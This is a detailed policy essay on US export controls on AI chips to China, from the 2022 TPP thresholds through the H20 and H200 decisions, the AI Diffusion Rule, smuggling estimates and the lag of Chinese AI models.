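Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, but an asterisk marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page confirms. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, or 3.3 times the limit.

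Nvidia later designed the H20 for China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the chip's speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the export limit.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught by the 2022 test? | Caught by the 2023 test? |
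|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia had to change little to comply with the 2022 rules. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had reduced the link speed, which Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives as 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese companies could legally buy both chips for about a year.

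### The revision of October 2023

BIS closed this gap by dropping the link speed test, so any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a second measure, performance density, defined as the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

BIS wanted to stop companies from buying many small chips that would together be as powerful as the banned ones. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H100's density as about 19.4. If Nvidia divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so the density would stay the same and all four would need a licence.

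Data centre chips with somewhat lower scores fell into a middle category. Companies could sell them to China if they notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. The controls had widened noticeably within a year. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the new rules also covered powerful gaming chips and data centre chips too weak to train the most advanced models.

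BIS had also learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries, though it would presume approval for most buyers there. It asked for comments on whether to regulate renting chips over the internet, but did not yet do so.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell just below the middle category. That category began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

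The H20's TPP was less than a sixth of the H100's, but SemiAnalysis found the chip over 20% faster at running language models, probably because its memory is faster. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, 19% more than the H100's 3.35. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Both versions of BIS's rules limited chips' computing performance but not their memory speed.

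### High-bandwidth memory and the AI Diffusion Rule

In April 2024 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) made technical corrections to these rules. The important additions came in December. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) explains that BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, extended its control over foreign-made chipmaking tools containing American technology, and added 140 names to the Entity List. The memory controls made it harder for Huawei to build AI chips, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of HBM, because the controls did not cover memory inside a finished processor.

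In October 2024, analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered it. In response, BIS told chip factories in January 2025 to presume that any large, advanced processor needed a licence unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, was the most ambitious attempt to deny China AI chips. Chinese companies could smuggle chips out of almost any country or rent them there, so the rule divided the world into three tiers of access.

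The first tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could get chips with few restrictions. The third tier contained China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, where BIS would deny export licences by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Each of these could receive a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s with a TPP of 15,832 each. That was enough for one large data centre at the time. Companies that met strict security conditions could exceed this limit, and orders equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it.

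The rule would have made it much harder to move large numbers of chips through third countries. Small orders remained a weakness because a smuggler could split one large purchase among many front companies. Data centres abroad could still rent chips to Chinese customers for many purposes, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 directly to China. The rule also imposed quotas on friendly countries because of what China might do, and Poland and Israel were among those that resented it. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying.

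### Does compute decide what AI can do?

The case for denying China chips depends first on the idea that a country with fewer or worse chips will have worse AI. CSIS sums up the 2022 assumption as "performance = quality × quantity", where quality is the power of each chip and quantity is how many a developer can link together.

DeepSeek's R1 model, which is usually cited against the controls, is better evidence that the 2022 rules left a gap than that chips do not matter. R1 rivalled the best American models when it came out in January 2025, but CSIS (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, and an impressive earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the controls began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

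DeepSeek showed that good engineers can do more with each chip, but better methods spread quickly, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. Denying China chips could therefore preserve an American lead at the frontier while doing little to stop China from reaching any particular level of ability a year or two later. This matters a great deal if the worry is a specific military use, such as designing missiles, for which a slightly older model may be good enough.

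A more technical objection is that BIS measured the wrong thing when it set the TPP limit. Developers now improve models by having them write out long attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones, so how fast a chip runs a model also affects training. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, used this argument to urge BIS to block the H20. The institute accepts that compute matters and wants tighter controls, so the weakness of the TPP limit is not by itself an argument against denying China advanced chips.

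### Will the chokepoint hold?

Denying China technology also requires that China be unable to make it domestically. CSET describes the United States and a few democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and many key inputs. Even building an alternative to ASML's machines would mean matching decades of work by hundreds of specialised suppliers.

Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers and a motive they used to lack. A Chinese internet company would once have bought Nvidia's chips and ignored Huawei's, but it can no longer count on getting Nvidia's. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists Huawei's 910C at a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H100's, and its 910B at 5,120, more than twice the H20's.

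These scores show that Huawei can design a strong chip, but not how many it can produce, how reliable the chips are or how good their software is. A chokepoint in manufacturing would mainly limit the number of chips. China was already trying to build its own chip industry by 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition. They probably made it more urgent, and this effect should grow the longer they last. Denial looks strongest as a way to gain time, and its supporters need to explain what the United States will do with that time.

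### Will allies comply?

BIS can threaten foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, but it needs their governments to inspect shipments, punish violations, and control tools and parts that contain nothing American. These governments share many American worries about China, but their companies would lose sales because of a policy Washington chose.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new rules on foreign-made tools, and The Asia Group expected both to announce related controls in exchange. This suggests allies will cooperate if they keep some say over the terms. If Washington pushes too hard, allied companies have a reason to design American parts out of their products, which would weaken the foreign direct product rule.

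### Do the benefits justify the lost sales?

Even a policy that slowed China down could do the United States more harm than good. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. American chip companies pay for research largely out of their sales, so losing the Chinese market could eventually slow American progress too. In comments to BIS on the 2022 rules, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage.

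Both sides of the debate over export controls can appeal to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats American leadership in science and technology as necessary for national security. An official can read this as a reason to stop China from catching up or as a reason to protect the income of the companies that give the United States its lead.

BIS described the potential harm in detail, including better missile targeting, faster cyberattacks and wider surveillance, but did not estimate how much the controls would reduce the risk. That reduction is very hard to estimate, whereas lost sales are much easier to count and may therefore get too much weight in the argument. Someone who thinks advanced AI could decide a war over Taiwan would see $17 billion a year in lost sales as an acceptable loss. The case for controls is less clear for a chip like the H20, because a Chinese customer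 who cannot buy it may buy from Huawei instead.

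## The case for making China depend on American chips

Some opponents of chip controls think that selling to China would help the United States stay ahead. Their strategy, dependence, is to keep China and other countries reliant on American chips and software by selling to them. Supporters of dependence and supporters of denial both want dominance, a lead large enough to set the terms on which others use a technology. They disagree about whether selling chips to China adds to that lead or reduces it.

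Dominance was official policy by July 2025. Trump, quoted at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. An ecosystem here means chips, software, models and the people who build on them, so the number of users matters as well as the quality of the technology. According to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, the plan offered complete packages of American AI technology to allies and called for wider export controls on adversaries. It did not propose selling more to China.

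The best-known advocates of making China depend on American chips were David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In July 2025 Sacks said that the United States should keep its best chips from China but that the H20 was a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). When advocates of a harder line criticised him that autumn, he answered that he was a "China hawk" who wanted to win the AI race (Bloomberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*).

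Sacks gave his fullest explanation in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, a December 2025 interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt. He said China should get "lagging" chips but not "leading-edge" ones, and he called this a bipartisan policy that went back to Biden. That is true of the H20, which Biden's rules allowed, but not of the H200, which scores more than three times the limit Biden's officials set. Sacks was returning to the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

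### Will China replace American chips anyway?

Sacks argued that China is the world's second-largest chip market and that Huawei would get all of it if American companies left. Huawei could then spend the revenue on expanding production and export cheap chips worldwide. Every H200 sold in China, he argued, would take a sale from Huawei and slow its expansion.

Huang thinks China's shift away from American chips is well under way. He told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which The Transcript Desk published as *Jensen Huang*, he said that American policy had accelerated China's chip industry and pushed its AI developers towards Chinese designs. He also thought China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has plenty of electricity and empty data centres.

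Patel replied that China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and so remains several generations behind in manufacturing. He cited estimates that it can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. He said Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. "So they use twice as many," Huang said. Patel doubted that Huawei could make enough chips for that, but Huang said the company was already shipping millions.

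Sacks's argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year and Huawei can make one million. If Nvidia sells China another 500,000, Huawei still sells all of its chips, and China has 50% more. If Huawei can make two million, Nvidia's 500,000 could replace 500,000 of Huawei's, leaving China with no more chips than before. Nvidia's sales therefore hurt Huawei least, and help Chinese AI most, when Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

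Sacks could answer that Huawei and its investors look several years ahead, so they will build more factories if they expect to have the market to themselves, even if they can already sell every chip they make. This is reasonable, but Nvidia's sales would discourage them only if they believed those sales would be allowed to continue, and American policy on the H20 changed twice within four months in 2025.

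### Do developers stay with the software they learn on?

Nvidia's customers adopt its software platform, CUDA, along with its chips. Researchers usually write models in a general programming framework, which uses CUDA's libraries to run each calculation efficiently on Nvidia's hardware. Engineers also write their own small programs, called kernels, to speed up particular steps. Moving to Huawei's chips means replacing the libraries, rewriting the kernels and finding whatever no longer works. Each developer who stays with CUDA makes it more useful to the others, because they share code and fix each other's problems.

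Sacks said that China's several hundred thousand AI developers would rather stay with Nvidia but would start writing for Huawei if they had to. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers were in China. He was especially worried about models that anyone can download. If the best Chinese models ran best on Huawei's chips, a company in Africa or the Middle East that wanted to use them would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

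Patel pointed out that the largest American developers already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic's models run on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work, which most customers do not want to do. Both seem right, which suggests that software ties small companies to Nvidia much more tightly than large ones. But the Chinese companies that worry American officials most are large enough to do the work of switching.

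Patel also observed that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones had sold well in China without stopping Chinese companies from building strong competitors. Huang answered that a driver can easily change brands, whereas computing platforms such as x86, the design behind most PC processors, have lasted for decades. His answer is good for customers who choose for themselves but weaker when a government can order companies to switch, and Beijing was already discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

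### Do sales to China pay for American research?

Nvidia's finances make it hard to believe that the company needs Chinese customers to pay for its next generation of chips, an argument chip companies often make. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research in the year to January 2025, a tenth of its revenue. At that rate, its $17 billion of sales in China and Hong Kong supported about $1.7 billion of research. Nvidia spent almost $34 billion buying back its own shares that year, so it could have replaced the $1.7 billion many times over.

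Nvidia's revenue also rose from about $130 billion one year to about $216 billion the next, although it sold China hardly any AI chips after April 2025. When customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, a sale to China may only replace a sale to one of them.

The argument that Chinese customers help pay for American research is stronger for American makers of chipmaking machines, some of which have earned more than a third of their revenue in China in recent years. But selling those machines would help China stop depending on American chips, so the goal of funding American research conflicts with the goal of keeping China dependent.

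### How much leverage would the United States gain?

If Chinese companies rely on Nvidia, Washington could threaten to cut them off. Sacks spoke of the value of "maintaining a Chinese dependency" on older chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had put it more crudely in July 2025, saying the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch called this argument "ridiculous".

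ZTE's collapse in 2018 shows that a threat to cut off supplies can work on a company that needs a constant supply of parts. But Chinese developers would keep the AI chips they already had, so Washington could withhold only the next generation of chips, software updates and repairs. Each time the United States uses the threat, it also gives all other Chinese customers a reason to look for another supplier.

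Selling chips to China would also give China leverage over the United States. A company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year in China has a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off, and China could retaliate by restricting supplies it dominates, such as rare earths and other materials.

I think supporters of dependence have not resolved a tension in their argument. Chinese companies will depend on American chips only if those chips are much better than Huawei's, but then selling them substantially boosts Chinese AI. If Huawei's chips are nearly as good, sales do little harm but give Washington little leverage. Huang tends to stress how much computing power China already has when he discusses the risks of selling, and how valuable Nvidia's platform is when he discusses the benefits.

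Patel pressed Huang on the risks, citing Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws and that the company initially kept from the public. Patel argued that if American developers reached such abilities first, they would have time to repair the flaws before China could exploit them. More chips would also let China run more copies of such a model, and a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States should always have the best chips first and more of them. But he thought China already had enough computing power to train such a model, and he wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for.

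### How dependence differs from engagement

Supporters of dependence, like supporters of engagement, favor trade with China. But Clinton hoped that trade would free Chinese workers from the state, while Sacks made no prediction about how China would govern itself. Because his argument doesn't depend on political change in China, it isn't undermined by the country's failure to liberalize, which discredited engagement.

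The two strategies also rest on different views of how trade affects the countries involved. Barshefsky argued that China would keep the peace because it needed prosperous customers, and the United States would benefit from China's stability, so both countries could gain. Sacks wanted China to need the United States more than the United States needed China. Chinese officials could support joining the WTO in 2000 because it would make China richer, but they have an obvious reason to resist when Washington wants to make the country's developers "addicted."

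A little of the hope behind engagement remains. Sacks warned that if the world used Chinese technology, that technology would spread Chinese values instead of American ones, although his concern was other countries' choices, not reform in China. Huang's proposal for a dialogue between researchers is closer to engagement because it assumes that regular contact can change how China behaves.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

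The Trump administration began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025) discusses this reversal.

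Trump's own account, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20, was mostly about the price. He called the H20 an old chip that Huawei could match and said he wanted the United States to get something for releasing Nvidia from the restriction. He expected Huang to return to ask about selling an "unenhanced" version of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and compared such a sale to selling another country a fighter jet with 20% less capability.

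On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The government's share also rose to 25%. According to the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*, the chips would go from Taiwan to the United States for a security inspection, and Nvidia would pay an import duty before sending them on to China. They would probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but lets the government tax imports.

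Such a payment does not make a sale safer, because if an H200 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid the duty. The payment makes more sense if officials had already judged the sale harmless and wanted to raise money, but then it is unclear why the chip needed a licence.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

BIS put the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule does not include the 25% charge, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes as a tariff. The rule's ceiling for case-by-case review is a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications show which chips fall below it.

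| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the performance limit, so BIS probably chose the number to include it. The B200 exceeds both limits. Half a B200 would fall below both, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. But it would still not qualify as a new chip, because BIS accepts only products that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit under the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

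A Chinese company could still match the arithmetic speed of one B200 with about 2.3 H200s. This would use more electricity and need more links between chips, but Huang himself argues that China can manage both. By his reasoning, keeping China one generation behind slows it less than Sacks's distinction between leading and lagging chips suggests.

The 50% volume cap is generous because BIS counts every unit shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Americans had bought a million H200s, for example, China could receive 500,000, about ten times the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India or Israel. But the cap will now grow slowly, as American customers buy newer chips instead.

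BIS also required exporters to confirm that the chips were not for military use. If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application without BIS's approval. Read literally, this rule would stop a Chinese developer from training a model on rented H200s and then releasing it for anyone to download. That would undermine one of Huang's main reasons for selling the chips, since he wants China's open models to run best on American chips.

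Alperovitch had supported the GAIN Act, a bill that would have made chip companies meet American demand before selling to countries such as China. BIS's rule has a similar condition, which also covers the factory capacity that American customers need. The condition protects American AI companies from shortages, but it does not limit how much the chips help Chinese AI companies.

### Exports to allies and Chinese companies abroad

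Making countries other than China depend on American chips has been less controversial. On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. The program asks groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and offers government help with financing them abroad. If a ministry in Kenya adopts such a package, it will probably keep using American chips when it expands. Huang and those who want to deny China chips can both accept this, as long as the chips do not end up serving China.

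After the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, under a requirement dating from 2023. A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing rules. Oddly, BIS still reviews an H200 sale to a company in Shanghai case by case but presumes that it will refuse a sale of the same chip to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

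Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres that others owned. Renting out computing time is arguably not an export, which left BIS's authority over it in doubt. According to Introl, the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rentals under export controls. In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS required a licence for the chips themselves.

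Morrison Foerster expl(ains) that a data centre operator cannot stay under the rule's threshold by dividing its work for Chinese companies among several sites that share resources, because BIS counts those sites together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. It took effect on 19 November, and centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing in 2025.

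The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual for an export control and suggests that the Commerce Department had lost some of its influence over chip policy.

The November rule fits poorly with a strategy of dependence. Renting gives Washington more leverage than selling, because a Chinese company can lose access overnight to American chips it rents in Malaysia, but not to H200s it owns in Shanghai. Yet by the end of 2026 the United States had opened a route for sales and restricted rentals. Officials were probably responding to reports of evasion and not thinking about leverage.

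### Megaspeed and the hearings

Many of those reports concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

For years, Jensen Huang said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). On 1 December two House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall, CBS News reported.

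Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He also wrote that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or thought she was a spy. Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect smuggling, but he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

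The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by describing a global race to develop AI. However people viewed China, he said, "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If advanced chips were reaching China, he wanted that door "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. In his statement, Huang wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" and argued that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He and Scott both described AI as a race but drew opposite conclusions about selling chips to China.

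Sacks's argument for dependence requires the US government to control which chips China gets, and smuggled Blackwell chips in Shanghai would mean that it was failing to do so. People who take legal risks to obtain Nvidia's chips must also value them far more than the alternatives. This supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia, but it counts against his claim that China can easily manage without it.

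During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

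### Bills in Congress

Nearly all the changes since January 2025 have come from the executive branch, which can reverse them as quickly as it reversed the H20 ban. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to limit the executive branch's freedom to make such changes, but none of the three most prominent had become law by early December 2026.

The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips to China much like foreign arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, a week after BIS published its H200 rule. The president could veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him, so the bill's practical effect might be smaller than the committee vote suggests.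 But Congress would at least learn from the notifications who was buying the chips.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Companies would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. One way to verify location is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Supporters of dependence have good reason to want location verification, since they need to know which chips China has, and the AI Action Plan itself recommended exploring it. Nvidia has objected to building in controls that hackers might exploit.

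The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, and would extend American rules to their companies if they refused. This would risk causing the same resentment among friendly countries as the AI Diffusion Rule did. But it would also address the weakest part of Sacks's argument, which is that China will stay dependent on American chips only while it cannot make good ones itself. A supporter of dependence could, without contradiction, vote to sell China H200s and to deny it the machines it needs to make its own replacements.

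## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Supporters of denial expected chip controls to weaken Chinese AI by limiting China's computing power. Supporters of dependence expected the controls to strengthen Huawei and help Chinese technology spread abroad. Both can be partly right, because China's computing power, the lag of its best models, its chip output and the foreign use of its models can move in different directions.

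### China's share of the world's compute

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The method leaves out memory and software, which makes Huawei's chips look somewhat better than they are in practice.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, has counted chips both by where they went and by who owns them. In October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* combined customs records with estimates of Chinese production and reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner, using sales estimates, company accounts and analysts' research. It estimates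 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Five American companies owned more than 70%, with Google alone owning about 25%.

The 5% excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up roughly another 3% of the world total. Including them brings China's share to about 8%, reasonably close to 10% given that the two counts use different methods and dates.

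China has far less compute than the United States, as supporters of denial predicted. The controls are probably a large part of the reason, but American companies also spent so heavily on data centres in these years that China's share might have fallen anyway.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists have described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators found about a quarter of the total, though the paper puts the possible range at 10% to 80%. The central estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

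The second method counts sales inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers had obtained without a dealer. This gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods produced a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

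The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers based their detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. The cases of Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro account for about 90% of the reported chips, and courts had not tested most of the allegations. Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

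None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which are hard to count because the rentals don't appear in Chinese customs records. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast is for a complete cut-off, which the November 2026 rule may not achieve, but it suggests that rented chips matter a great deal to Moonshot and that counts of chips inside China understate what Chinese developers can use.

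### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese companies make the best open models, which anyone can download, so researchers often use the lag of open models as a measure of China's lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

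Other tests show longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading open model on that test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

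The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. A likely reason is that public questions, or similar ones, end up in the training data. If so, public benchmarks understate how far open models trail the frontier on unfamiliar problems.

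Researchers can disagree about how far behind even a single model is. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis index to match V3 with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, and put the lag at almost ten months.

It is hard to see a steady trend in these results. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, open models were about three months behind in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives approximate scores from the same index for the best American and Chinese models. By these scores, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September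 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3.

The controls have not produced the large and growing American lead in AI models that Sullivan's policy might have led people to expect. But these comparisons all use publicly available models, and American companies sometimes withhold stronger ones, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos.

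### Behind on benchmarks and behind in use

A benchmark usually tests a model on a fixed set of questions, and the score doesn't depend on how many people can use the model. Using it across an economy or an army also requires enough chips to run it for everyone who needs it. A Chinese company could match an American model within three months and still lack the chips to run nearly as many copies.

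A rough calculation shows how large this deployment lag could be. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would reach the current American level after:

ln(7.2) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.65 years, or about 20 months

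This calculation is only an illustration, because China may not match the world's growth rate and the chips China rents abroad are not counted. Chinese developers can also get more use out of each chip by designing smaller models. Z.ai has said that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

Revenue is another sign of a deployment gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did together. Chinese companies often charge less, so their share of use is probably higher than their share of revenue.

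Being behind in use could eventually make Chinese models worse. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users, which requires many users. Whether the lag in quality or the lag in use matters more depends on the danger. A few copies of a good model might be enough to help design a missile, but the mass hacking that Patel described to Huang would require a great many copies.

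### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, the model wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and Epoch AI found that it rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips than expected.

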